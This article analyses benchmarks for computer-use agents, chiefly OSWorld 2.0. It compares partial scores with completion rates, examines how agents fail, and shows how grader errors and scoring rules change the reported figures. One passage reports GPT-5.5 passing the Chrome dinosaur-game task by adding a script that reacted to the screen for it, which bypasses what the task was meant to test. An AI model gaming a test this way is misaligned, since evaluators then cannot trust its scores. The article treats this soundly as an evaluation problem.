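Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of satisfying each of 27 checkpoints at some point, and a 1% chance of later undoing each one it satisfies. Its final checkpoint pass rate is $0.99 \times 0.99$, or 98%. If the checkpoints are independent, the agent completes 58% of its tasks, compared with 76% if it never undid any checkpoints. In some of the failed runs, it will have satisfied every checkpoint at some point, but never all at the same time.

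In the expense claim, final-state grading gives the same result as if the agent had never attached the right receipt, so neither the partial score nor the completion rate shows that the checkpoint would have passed earlier.

The horizon residual is also harder to interpret when the agent undoes earlier work. If the tester records a stage as passed when the agent finishes it, and the agent later breaks it, multiplying the recorded rates overstates the final completion rate. The stage-by-stage formula is exact only if the agent keeps every stage intact until the end, or if the final check also covers all the earlier stages.

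Deng and colleagues saved a copy of the code after every milestone and ran the tests on each copy, so they could see when damage occurred. They tracked when each test passed, failed and sometimes passed again. In about 40% of the failures that Jin and colleagues attributed to earlier edits, the agent's latest change had broken a test that was passing before.

A computer-use benchmark could save the contents of its websites and files at intervals and run the grader on each copy. Most checkpoints fail early in a run because the agent hasn't reached them yet, so those failures don't necessarily indicate mistakes. A change from pass to fail would be more useful, though it can be harmless if the agent has deleted a draft to replace it with a better one.

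## Measured scores and the requirements agents miss

The best published completion rate for computer-use agents on OSWorld 2.0 rose from 20.6% in June 2026 to 41.7% by September. Part of that rise comes from changes to the test. XLANG Lab publishes the benchmark in dated releases because correcting a task, a website or the surrounding software can change the scores, and it advises comparing results only within one release. Published results also differ in which tasks they cover, how many runs they average and which language model grades the open-ended checks.

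### The June 2026 results

XLANG Lab ran seven models on all 108 tasks of the 24 June release, with a limit of 500 steps per task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the checks that needed a language model. Most of the models used their highest reasoning setting.

| Model | Tool calls per step | Partial score | Completion rate | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | several | 54.8% | 20.6% | $72 |
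| GPT-5.5 | several | 49.5% | 13.0% | $26 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | several | 48.9% | 18.2% | $34 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | one | 49.3% | 18.5% | $76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | one | 49.1% | 13.9% | $36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | one | 41.5% | 8.3% | $22 |
| MiniMax M3 | one | 22.3% | 4.6% | $2 |
| Kimi 2.6 | one | 22.1% | 4.6% | $7 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | one | 21.5% | 2.8% | $4 |

The gap between the two scores is about 18 points for each of the three weakest models and 31 to 37 points for the others. The weakest models earn too little partial credit to have a wide gap.

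When both models can make several calls per step, GPT-5.5 is 0.6 points ahead of Opus 4.7 on the partial score but 5.2 points behind on completion. This is the fairer comparison because GPT-5.5 always batches its calls. Most of Opus 4.7's lead in completion comes from batching, since it completed 15 tasks when limited to one call per step, compared with 14 for GPT-5.5. The lead is also small for a test of this size, with a standard error of about 5 points if we treat the two models' results as independent.

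A real difference is plausible, though, because GPT-5.5 prefers code and direct file changes, an approach XLANG Lab found efficient but brittle. In one task, the agent had to follow a video tutorial on animating a slide. GPT-5.5 identified the right effects but produced a series of finished images instead of the editable slide objects the task required. Work like this can earn some credit without completing the task.

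XLANG Lab also concludes that extra computation mostly adds partial credit. Claude Sonnet 4.6's results fit this conclusion. According to Steel.dev, raising its reasoning setting from medium to maximum increased its partial score from 33.9% to 41.5%, while its completion rate fell from 9.3% to 8.3%, a loss of one task. A comparison between models shows the opposite pattern. Opus 4.8 produced about six times as much text per task as GPT-5.5, and its lead was larger on completion (7.6 points) than on the partial score (5.3 points). That comparison changes the model as well as the amount of computation, so Sonnet's result is more informative, although a one-task difference is weak evidence.

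Dividing the cost per task by the completion rate gives the average cost per completed task, including money spent on failed runs. This was about $350 for Opus 4.8 with batched calls, compared with $196 for GPT-5.5 and $185 for Opus 4.7.

### Completion by task length

Two annotators timed each task and each gave a range, such as 10–30 minutes or 2–5 hours. XLANG Lab combined the midpoints of the two ranges into one expected time, then sorted the tasks into five groups. The table gives completion rates on the June release for the four models in this comparison, which leaves out Opus 4.8.

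| Expected human time | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 min | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| 45–90 min | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| 90–137 min | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 137–163 min | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 0% |
| 163–360 min | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the decline comes after 137 minutes. The percentages imply that GPT-5.5 completed 14 of the 70 shorter tasks and one of the 38 longer ones, although that total of 15 is one more than its overall completion rate implies. If length made no difference, the chance of so few of its completions being among the longest 38 tasks would be only about 1%. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because we chose the dividing line after looking at the results.

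The zeros in the last row are weaker evidence than they look. An agent that could complete 16% of such tasks would still have a 5% chance of completing none of the 17. All four models scored zero, but they attempted the same tasks, so a few unusually hard ones would have affected them all.

Partial credit seems to fall as tasks get longer, although XLANG Lab says that it stays high on the longest tasks while completion collapses. In its own comparison of human and agent difficulty, the lab averaged each task's partial score over five models. The average was below 0.3 for 76% of tasks that take a person more than two hours, 57% of tasks that take between 30 minutes and two hours, and 44% of shorter ones. These averages include weak models, so the strongest agents may have kept more of their credit on long tasks. But most models seem to get little done on long tasks, rather than nearly finishing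 them.

Short tasks weren't reliably easy either. Only 11% of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour had an average score above 0.7. The time a person needs is a poor guide to how hard a task is for an agent when the task requires quick reactions or close visual attention. A person can close a moving pop-up in a second or two, but an agent chooses where to click from a screenshot, and the pop-up may have moved before it clicks.

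### Scores since June

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, gives both scores for three models under the same conditions. Anthropic used the August release of OSWorld 2.0 with XLANG Lab's later corrections, and also fixed the setup and grading of some tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 graded the open-ended checks. The limit was again 500 steps, and each score is an average over five runs.

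| Model, August release with fixes | Partial score | Completion rate | Gap | Average on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.9% | 36.1% | 36.8 points | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 39.6% | 35.8 points | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | 36.2 points | 62% |

Both scores are about five points higher for the strongest of these models than for the weakest, so the gap between the scores hardly changes. As in the comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1, higher completion narrows the gap by roughly as much as better scores on unfinished tasks widen it. Both Fable models may be slightly better than the table suggests, because they scored zero on any task where Anthropic's safeguards against misuse intervened.

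These scores aren't comparable with those from June. Steel.dev lists earlier partial scores of 66.1% for Fable 5 and 70.6% for Opus 5, so both models gained, by 6.8 and 4.8 points, when Anthropic retested them on the revised tasks. Completion rates may have shifted by more. Snorkel AI's run of Opus 5 produced a partial score of 68.3% and a completion rate of 31.4%, and that completion rate is eight points below Anthropic's later figure. A substantial part of the 21-point difference between Opus 4.8 in June and Fable 5.1 in September could therefore come from the test and the setup.

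Steel.dev lists both scores for several other systems. In the table below, only the Muse Spark 1.3 result has a stated release (August). Most of the figures come from the systems' developers, and two come from Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark.

| System | Who ran it | Partial score | Completion rate | Average on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simular Sai | Simular | 73.0% | 28.3% | 62% |
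| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 68.3% | 31.4% | 54% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 66.9% | 32.0% | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 62.7% | 27.3% | 49% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Alibaba | 52.3% | 19.4% | 41% |

Simular Sai has the highest partial score here but only the third-highest completion rate. It leads GPT-5.6 Sol by ten points on partial score but by only one point on completion. Differences in setup could explain some of this, but a ten-point lead in partial credit doesn't guarantee many more finished tasks.

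The newest results use another version, OSWorld 2.1. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a model released in November, compares five models on the benchmark's offline set, presumably the tasks that don't need the open web. The partial scores are 89.3% for Fable 5.2, 87.2% for Claude Opus 5.5, 83.5% for Fable 5.1, 81.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The page doesn't name the grader or give completion rates.

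Fable 5.2's 89.3% is 11.4 points above the 77.9% that Fable 5.1 scored in September, but only 5.8 of those points can be due to the newer model, because Fable 5.1 scores 5.6 points higher on the new task set. GPT-6 Astra's scores also differ between task sets. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives it 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The times are simulated, and Steel.dev identifies both percentages as partial scores on the August release's offline tasks. It also lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 69.2% on those tasks, which is the best of three runs rather than an average.

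We can work out what Fable 5.2's completion rate would be for a given average on its unfinished tasks. Rearranging the earlier formula gives

$$C = \frac{P-U}{1-U}$$

A partial score of 89.3% isn't enough to determine how many tasks the model completed. If its unfinished tasks averaged 62%, as Fable 5.1's did in September, it completed about 72% of the set. If they averaged 80%, it completed about 47%. The lower figure is plausible because a stronger model probably gets further on the tasks it fails.

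The newest models have pass rates on a related benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, which tests long professional tasks. Snorkel AI lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 47.5% and Fable 5.2 at 46.9% on version 1.1. Only about a third of the benchmark's public tasks name a graphical program as the main tool, according to XLANG Lab, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the models handle a screen and mouse.

### The difficulties XLANG Lab looked for

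OSWorld 2.0 tags every task with the kinds of difficulty it contains. There are ten tags, and a task can have several. The expense claim, for example, has unstated facts (the employee number is in an old report), several sources to reconcile, a tutorial to follow and a change partway through.

A low score on tasks with a certain tag doesn't show that the tagged difficulty caused the failures. An agent can fail before it reaches the difficult part, or find a way around it. XLANG Lab therefore examined individual runs by Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and MiniMax M3 and gave each run one of three labels for every tag on the task:

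- *Handled* means that the agent reached the difficulty and dealt with it.
- *Blocked* means that the agent reached it and failed because of it.
- *Untested* means that the agent never reached it, failed for another reason or took a shortcut past it.

One task requires playing the dinosaur game built into Chrome, to test whether an agent can keep up with a moving screen. GPT-5.5 got a passing score by adding a script to the page that read the pixels and pressed the keys. XLANG Lab labelled the run untested because the script, rather than the agent, had reacted to the screen.

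XLANG Lab concludes from these labels that agents are weakest when they must infer unstated facts, track many items, choose between conflicting sources or respond to changes midway. It also says agents score lowest on these difficulties, but the average scores don't support that. The next table gives the partial score and completion rate for each tag on the June release, along with the average score on unfinished tasks, calculated from those two figures.

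| Difficulty | Tasks | Opus 4.7, partial / complete | Opus 4.7, unfinished | GPT-5.5, partial / complete | GPT-5.5, unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several sources | 46 | 52.9% / 13.0% | 46% | 52.4% / 13.0% | 45% |
| Exact positions or shapes | 45 | 43.9% / 13.3% | 35% | 51.2% / 11.1% | 45% |
| Unstated facts | 43 | 50.4% / 18.6% | 39% | 47.3% / 14.0% | 39% |
| Many items | 43 | 52.5% / 11.6% | 46% | 50.6% / 14.0% | 43% |
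| Conflicting sources | 39 | 48.0% / 15.4% | 39% | 51.4% / 20.5% | 39% |
| Editing images, sound or 3D | 30 | 44.0% / 13.3% | 35% | 47.0% / 6.7% | 43% |
| Following a tutorial | 22 | 43.2% / 9.1% | 38% | 37.5% / 9.1% | 31% |
| Changes midway | 10 | 45.1% / 30.0% | 22% | 46.2% / 30.0% | 23% |
| Moving screen | 6 | 36.1% / 33.3% | 4% | 57.8% / 50.0% | 16% |
| Asking the user | 6 | 52.0% / 16.7% | 42% | 43.1% / 16.7% | 32% |

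Both models have partial scores of about 49% on the whole benchmark. They score slightly higher on tasks with many items to track, and within about two points of their overall scores on tasks with unstated facts or conflicting sources. Among the tags with more than ten tasks, both models have their lowest partial scores on tasks with a tutorial. XLANG Lab's conclusion could still be right, because its labels identify failures caused by the difficulty itself, which the averages can't do. But the conclusion depends on the lab's judgements about individual runs, and the scores don't independently confirm it.

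The table shows that the gap varies by kind of task. On unfinished tasks that involve many items or several sources, both models typically earn a little under half the credit. This makes sense, since an agent can process most of a list correctly and still miss one entry. Tasks with a moving screen are closer to all or nothing, because an agent that can't get past a pop-up can't do anything that comes after it. Tasks that change midway fall between the two, but there are only ten of them and each model failed seven, so the figure could easily be misleading.

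### One task, three ways to miss a change

A purchase-order task combines several of these difficulties. The agent has to add approved purchases to a spreadsheet, following budget rules and supplier restrictions that a manager posted in the team chat. New messages arrive while it works. One makes an exception for a single item, and a later one raises the hardware budget and changes the approved supplier. Approval for another purchase, a Salesforce product, also arrives late.

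The three agents failed in different ways. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a row that should have stayed unchanged. It should have added the new purchases below that row. Claude Opus 4.7 left the row unchanged but missed the late approval. MiniMax M3 found most of the early rules and some of the corrections, but it changed the same row, missed the approval and listed rejected purchases in its status log.

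According to XLANG Lab, agents that fail this task read the chat at the start and don't go back to check whether the rules have changed. Even when they see a correction, they often don't revise decisions they have already made. An agent that otherwise follows the rules can leave the task incomplete because of one late message, as Opus 4.7 did.

Failures with long lists can be much cruder. In a task to collect job applicants' CVs, MiniMax M3 identified the applicants but delivered only one of the expected files. It missed CVs that had arrived by email and others behind links or passwords. GPT-5.5 did well on a simpler task that required reconciling sources. It took a schedule of project defences from email attachments, compared it with the user's calendar, added the required events and removed only the personal ones that clashed.

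Agents lose some facts after finding them. They often keep what they have learned only in their reasoning, which they compress as a run gets longer. In the expense claim, Opus 4.7 read the daily-allowance rules early but had lost some of the exact details by the time it filled in the form.

### Skipping the final check

In many failed runs, the agent did the work but didn't check the result against the requirements. In the expense claim, Opus 4.7 checked the charges against the bank's records but didn't check the finished form and attachments, so it submitted them with mistakes.

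Checking is harder when a wrong result looks right. One task asks the agent to rebuild a metal bracket in a 3D design program from an engineering drawing. In a recorded run of 202 steps, the agent read the dimensions and wrote a program that produced a convincing bracket, but its exact geometry was wrong and the run scored 0.35. The agent needed to measure each feature and compare it with the drawing, because looking at the picture wouldn't have been enough.

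*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) independently supports the importance of checking. It audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had graded as failures. Among the runs that had actually failed, problems with planning or with checking and using feedback were more common than problems with carrying out an action or finding the right place on the screen. The benchmarks cover websites, business software and desktop control, so the pattern isn't limited to OSWorld 2.0.

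### Stopping early or running out of steps

To study how agents behaved over whole runs, XLANG Lab gave GPT-5.5 a structured report on each run, with the instruction, a summary of the actions, the outcome and the grader's feedback. GPT-5.5 labelled every behaviour that was meaningfully present, and people then verified the labels. The runs included GPT-5.5's own as well as its competitors'. The table gives the share of all 108 runs with each label.

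| Behaviour | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped with work unfinished or unchecked | 83% | 80% | 78% | 75% |
| Ran short of steps or time | 1% | 24% | 12% | 31% |
| Repeated attempts without progress | 56% | 91% | 81% | 95% |
| Drifted from the instruction or plan | 48% | 54% | 42% | 81% |
| Misread or missed something on the screen | 20% | 46% | 53% | 61% |

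Stopping too soon was far more common than running out of steps. GPT-5.5 hit the step limit in only one of its 108 runs. It used an average of 95 of the 500 steps allowed, and its completion rate was about the same with limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps. A higher limit wouldn't have helped unless it also used the extra steps to check and correct its work.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, ran out of steps in about a quarter of its runs, so the step limit probably did keep it from completing some tasks. MiniMax M3 ran out even more often, but it also spent much of its time repeating attempts that made no progress, and more steps might only have led to more of these attempts.

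The label for stopping early covers both agents that quit halfway and agents that finish the work but don't check it well enough. Another label applies when the final result is plausible or partly complete but doesn't meet the requirements. It is so broad that it mostly restates the grade and explains almost nothing. GPT-5.5 failed 94 runs and assigned this label to 92 of its own runs. For MiniMax M3, 103 runs failed and 103 received the label.

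### How much effort went into repair

XLANG Lab also estimated how agents divided their effort among activities, using windows of five steps. The largest shares went to working out what was on the screen (15.5%), understanding how tools behave (13.8%) and extracting information (12.8%). Carrying out the work took 10.1%, and checking it took 9.8%.

Recovery and repair together took less than 7% for every model. Opus 4.7 spent under 2% on recovery and about 3% on repair, while GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 spent close to 3% on each. XLANG Lab concludes that more self-repair should bring large gains.

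A small percentage alone isn't enough to support that conclusion, because agents would also spend little time on repairs if they rarely made mistakes or could fix each one with a single click. The figure matters because these agents left at least 79% of tasks unfinished, and GPT-5.5 usually did so with most of its steps unused. We still can't tell from the figure whether the agents failed to notice their mistakes, noticed and ignored them, or tried to repair them and failed.

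More repeated effort doesn't necessarily help either. Of the models studied, MiniMax M3 put the most effort into recovery and repair, yet it scored zero on 45% of tasks. The training experiment by Hu and colleagues is better evidence that repair matters.

### Changes that raised completion

Allowing several tool calls per step (batching) raised Opus 4.7's completion rate from 13.9% to 18.2% on the June release, with almost no change in its partial score. It raised Opus 4.8's completion rate from 18.5% to 20.6% and its partial score from 49.3% to 54.8%. One likely reason is that batching lets the agent do more within the step limit. With batching, Opus 4.7 averaged 597 calls per task, up from 318, in about half as many steps. The extra calls would help most in runs where the agent was close to finishing when it ran out of steps, and completing those runs adds little to the partial score.

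Besides changing the number of calls, the control program in Ma and colleagues' *LongHorizon-Harness* gives each subtask a fresh context and uses a separate checker. These changes address two of the weaknesses XLANG Lab found, forgotten details and missing checks. On the paper's 34 OSWorld 2.0 tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's completion rate rose from 20.6% to 35.3%, and its partial score rose from 55.8% to 66.9%. The gap between them narrowed from 35 points to 32.

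The average score on unfinished tasks rose from 44% to 49%, which suggests that the program helped even on tasks the agent still didn't finish, though the set of unfinished tasks changed between the two runs. If the program had only helped the agent fix small errors at the end of nearly complete runs, we would expect the remaining unfinished tasks to be harder and their average score to fall.

The evidence for higher completion is weaker than the 15-point increase suggests. With the new program, the agent completed eight tasks it had failed with the standard setup, but failed three it had completed. If the program made no difference, a split at least that uneven among 11 changed results would occur about 23% of the time. The program also differed from the standard setup in several ways, so even a reliable improvement wouldn't show which change was responsible. Ma and colleagues would need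 to remove the changes one at a time to identify it.

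## How the choice and accuracy of checks change the gap

Benchmark designers can widen or narrow the gap between the partial score and the completion rate by changing how finely they divide a task, how much each check counts and how they combine the results, even if agents behave the same way. Graders also make mistakes, and a small error rate can lower the completion rate much more than the partial score.

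### Splitting one outcome into several checks

Suppose a task has five outcomes and the agent achieves four of them. With one check per outcome, it scores 80%. If the designer splits each of the four achieved outcomes into five checks but keeps one check for the missed outcome, the agent passes 20 of 21 checks and scores 95% for the same work, though the task is still unfinished. If the designer instead splits only the missed outcome into five checks, and the agent fails them all, it passes 4 of 9 and scores 44%.

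The score changes because all the checks have equal weight, so splitting an outcome into several checks makes it count for more. If the designer divided each outcome's original 20% among its new checks, the score would stay at 80% unless the agent passed some of the new checks for the missed outcome, which would raise it.

Whether a checkpoint gives partial credit can greatly change an agent's score. In TheAgentCompany, a benchmark set in a simulated software company, one task is to fill in part of a US tax form (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024). One checkpoint, worth five points, requires all 16 answers to be correct. Another, worth three points, requires the agent to ask the finance director about two ambiguous questions. If the first checkpoint is all or nothing, an agent that asks the director but gets one answer wrong earns 3 of 8 points, or 37.5%. If the five points were divided evenly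 among the 16 answers, the same agent would earn about 96%.

Splitting one check into several does not change the completion rate, as long as the new checks together require exactly what the old one did. Adding a new requirement can lower the completion rate but never raise it. The partial score can rise or fall, depending on whether agents usually meet the new requirement.

### Checks that pass before the agent starts

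Some checks already pass when the task begins. For example, one check in OSWorld 2.0's purchase-order task requires a spreadsheet row to stay unchanged. If 5 of a task's 27 checks pass at the start, an agent that does nothing scores 18.5%. These checks catch damage, such as GPT-5.5 overwriting that row, but they also give agents credit for work they haven't done.

A designer can measure this free credit by running the grader on the starting state. If a share $b$ of the weight passes at the start and the agent's final score is $s$, the adjusted score is

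$$\frac{s-b}{1-b}$$

If the checkpoint score is rescaled to remove the credit available at the start, an agent that does nothing scores 0% and one that passes every check still scores 100%. With 18.5% of the credit available at the start, a score of 60% becomes about 51%.

Software tests are an extreme case. On an average SWE-Milestone task, an agent that changed nothing would pass about 99.7% of the tests, because nearly all of them check existing features. Deng and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring old and new tests separately.

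Agents can also earn credit on written tasks without doing the work. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) presents 130 healthcare and finance tasks in which an agent receives a brief request and a folder of files, then produces documents or spreadsheets. Some of the criteria are prohibitions, such as not inventing results for medical tests that nobody performed, and a blank document would satisfy many of them. Prohibitions make up 16% of the healthcare criteria and 8% of the finance criteria.

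### Weighting and pooling

Weights can correct for checks that are much easier or less important than others. In another of TheAgentCompany's tasks, the agent must set up a database program. Downloading the code earns one point, building the program earns three and launching it as a server earns two. An agent that only downloads the code scores 17%, but it would score 33% if the three checkpoints had equal weight.

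Pooling the checks from all tasks, as the Legal Agent Benchmark does, can also change the score, because tasks with more checks count for more. Suppose an agent passes all 90 criteria in the longest private task and half of the 44 in the shortest. It has completed one of the two tasks and its average task score is 75%, but it has passed 112 of 134 criteria, or 84%. If it instead passes everything in the shortest task and half of the criteria in the longest, it has still completed one task and averaged 75%, but the pooled rate is 66%.

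### Half credit, thresholds and gates

TheAgentCompany's published score combines partial credit with completion. If $r$ is the share of a task's points that the agent earns, and $f$ is 1 if it passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise, its score on the task is

$$0.5\,r + 0.5\,f$$

For example, one task asks the agent to manage a work schedule, notify colleagues and write a report. A run that earned 4 of the 8 points scored 25%. An unfinished task cannot score above 50%.

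Averaged over all tasks, the published score $S$ is halfway between the partial score $P$ and the completion rate $C$, so we can recover the partial score:

$$S = \frac{P+C}{2} \qquad\text{so}\qquad P = 2S - C$$

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in Xu and colleagues' results, had a published score of 39.3% and completed 30.3% of the tasks. It therefore earned 48.3% of the points on an average task. The gap between partial score and completion was 18 points, twice the 9-point gap between the published figures. Unfinished tasks earned an average of 26% of their points, but treating the published score as the partial score would put that average at only 13%.

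A newer implementation, Inspect Evals' *The Agent Company* (2026), reports task completion separately from the share of checkpoints passed, so readers don't have to derive them from a combined score.

Other benchmarks count a task as passed if its score is high enough. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 46 command-line tasks. Each task score is a weighted average over its subtasks, and the main results count 95% or higher as a pass. The strongest model, Grok 4.5, passed 13 tasks (28.3%) but got full marks on only nine (19.6%). Its average task score was 51%.

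Li and colleagues also give the distribution of scores across all 782 runs, which shows how the pass rate would change with the threshold.

| Lowest score that counts as a pass | Share of runs that pass |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3.2% |
| 95% | 6.4% |
| 85% | 15.1% |
| 75% | 17.9% |
| 50% | 28.5% |

Lowering the threshold from 100% to 95% doubles the pass rate. Some tolerance is arguably reasonable because some subtasks have continuous scores, such as how closely the agent reproduces a published measurement. A run can therefore fall slightly short of 100% without missing a whole requirement.

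If checks are pass-or-fail and equally weighted, the number an agent can miss under a 95% threshold depends on how many the task has. The agent has to pass every check in a task with fewer than 20, but it can miss one of 27 or two of 55. *AgencyBench* (2026) sets its threshold at 60%, which would let an agent miss 10 of 27.

Finley and colleagues applied several rules to the same DAYJOB attempts. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model they tested.

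| What counts as a pass | Healthcare | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Every criterion met | 24.7% | 23.9% |
| At most one criterion missed | 37.8% | 32.9% |
| At least 90% of criteria met | 62.4% | 58.3% |

About half of the healthcare attempts that failed the strict rule had met at least 90% of the criteria. Some of those may have been nearly usable, but we can't tell from the percentage alone because DAYJOB weights all its criteria equally. In one task, the agent must decide whether a fund's reports are ready to send to a client. Someone has entered a share price as rand when the source gives it in South African cents, so a position worth about $260,000 appears to be worth $26 million. An agent could find the error but wrongly say that the reports can go out once someone confirms the currency unit, without correcting the price. It would miss only one of the 20 criteria and pass at 95%, but the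 client could receive false figures.

A gate, which is a requirement the agent must meet before any other work earns credit, can prevent this. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the benchmark's tasks use gates, followed by a more detailed score. In one task, the agent must write instructions to control a cutting machine, and it scores zero if the tool would collide with something. Otherwise, 70% of the score depends on the share of the finished surface within 0.3 mm of the intended shape, and 30% on the share within 2 mm.

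In another task, the agent has to turn an orchestral recording into a printed score, a music file and a screenshot. Claude Opus 4.7 exported the music file, but the grader couldn't confirm the other two, so it gave the run a zero without checking the notes.

Gates narrow the gap by lowering the partial score. They don't lower the completion rate, because a task that fails a required check is unfinished anyway. They also make zeros harder to interpret, because an agent that scores zero may have done most of the work and omitted one file. Snorkel AI's archived *Agents' Last Exam* leaderboard lists Opus 5.5 with an average score of 63.2% and a pass rate of 38.2%. Its unfinished tasks averaged 40%, but this average could include many good attempts that failed a gate.

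The next table applies each rule to one invented run that passes 26 of 27 equally weighted checks.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of checks passed | 96.3% |
| TheAgentCompany's formula | 48.1% |
| Pass at 60% or 95% | Pass |
| Every check required | Fail |
| Gate, if the missed check is the gate | 0% |

### Small grading errors on long lists of checks

If a grader wrongly fails 1% of the checks that an agent has satisfied, and these errors are independent, a perfect run with 27 checks has a $0.99^{27}$, or 76%, chance of passing them all. The grader therefore marks about 24% of perfect runs as unfinished, while their average partial score falls only from 100% to 99%. With 55 checks, it marks 42% of perfect runs as unfinished.

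Graders can also pass checks that should fail, but at the same error rate this affects the measured completion rate much less. A run that missed one of the 27 checks is counted as complete only if the grader is wrong on that check and right on the other 26, which has a probability of $0.01 \times 0.99^{26}$, or about 0.8%. If the agent missed two, the probability is less than 0.01%. Runs with one missed check would have to be about 31 times as common as perfect runs for the two kinds of error to cancel out. A grader that is right 99% of the time in both directions will therefore usually report too low a completion rate.

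Grading errors aren't always independent, because a badly written check may fail correct work every time. OSWorld 2.0 has roughly 2,940 checks, so 1% of them is about 29. If 29 such faulty checks were each in a different task, 27% of the benchmark's tasks would be impossible to complete, but if they were all in two tasks, less than 2% would be. Grading the same run twice can reveal random errors but not these, because a faulty check gives the same wrong result both times.

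Audits have found many more faults than this in some benchmarks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examined SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 software tasks graded by hidden tests, and estimated that about 30% of them were broken. Some tests required implementation details that the instructions didn't mention, so they failed working solutions. Others covered too little of the requested feature and let incomplete solutions pass.

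Models can pass some broken tasks. The best models passed 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro, so if 30% of its tasks are broken, they passed at least a third of the broken ones. The audit therefore shows that the pass rate is unreliable, but not whether it is too high or too low.

Inspect Evals reports similar problems in TheAgentCompany. Some of the original graders require exact text matches, so they fail correct answers over minor formatting differences. Others penalise agents for omitting results that the task never asked for. Inspect Evals offers alternative grading for some of these tasks. Xu and colleagues had tried to limit one kind of error by giving full credit when the final work was correct but a checker had misjudged an intermediate step.

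### How well automatic judges assess whole runs

Writing a reliable program for every check is slow, especially when a task has many acceptable results. A language model can instead examine a record of the run and decide whether the agent followed the instruction. *AGENTHORIZON* (Lù, Vattikonda et al., 2026) tested how reliably models can do this for long computer tasks.

The researchers had people write pairs of similar instructions and record themselves carrying out each one on a computer. A recording counts as a valid run when shown with its own instruction and as a failed run when shown with the other, although the failed run still looks competent from start to finish. In one 115-step recording, for example, the person draws a pentagon, colours it and exports the design, but the swapped instruction asks for a triangle. The final dataset has 523 valid runs and 850 failed ones, with a median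 length of 121 steps.

The table gives results for four judges on the 528 hardest runs. Three could use tools to search the record, while the fourth, Qwen, received screenshots and actions in a single request. The last two columns show the calculated completion rate that each judge's verdicts would produce for agents that actually complete 20% or 80% of their tasks.

| Judge | Valid runs accepted | Failed runs rejected | Reported rate if 20% is true | Reported rate if 80% is true |
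|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.8% | 90.0% | 22% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.6% | 89.7% | 21% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7% | 75.4% | 35% | 66% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 93.8% | 61.5% | 50% | 83% |

With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the reported rate for the weaker agent would be almost right, but only because the judge would wrongly accept about as many runs as it wrongly rejected. About 36% of the runs it accepted would be failures. For the stronger agent, it would reject so many valid runs that the reported rate would be 21 percentage points too low. Judge errors can therefore make the difference between two agents look smaller than it is.

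Opus 4.7 accepted one run in which the person finished the requested project work but posted the update to an all-staff channel, which the instruction hadn't asked for. It rejected a valid run because it incorrectly judged that a copy of some code was in the wrong folder. Unwanted side effects were the hardest type of failure for the judges to identify, and a judge that checks only for the requested result can easily miss them.

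These error rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary runs. Lù and colleagues chose the 528 runs because three other models often misjudged them, and the failed runs are close to correct by design. On the 683 easier runs, the average of the two accuracy rates was 93% for GPT-5.5 and 95% for Opus 4.7. The judges also had only screenshots and action logs, whereas OSWorld 2.0's graders can inspect the final files and records. The judges assessed whole runs, so the error rates don't measure how often a language model would misjudge a single checkpoint.

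### Work that passes every check but isn't usable

Even an accurate grader can report too high a completion rate if the checks leave out something the user needs. The best evidence comes from software, where researchers can compare automated test results with a maintainer's decision about whether to merge a change (accept it into the project).

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* examined Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts at 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. About 38% of its runs passed the tests written by the projects' developers. METR then reviewed 15 of the proposed changes by hand and found none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed all the developers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of these four. The original developers had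 needed an average of 1.3 hours per task, so the agent's work could still have saved time.

That study was small, and its reviewers weren't the projects' maintainers. A larger follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), recruited four active maintainers from three projects. They reviewed 296 changes by five AI models without being told who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of those, so some of their rejections of AI work probably reflect differences in judgement between maintainers.

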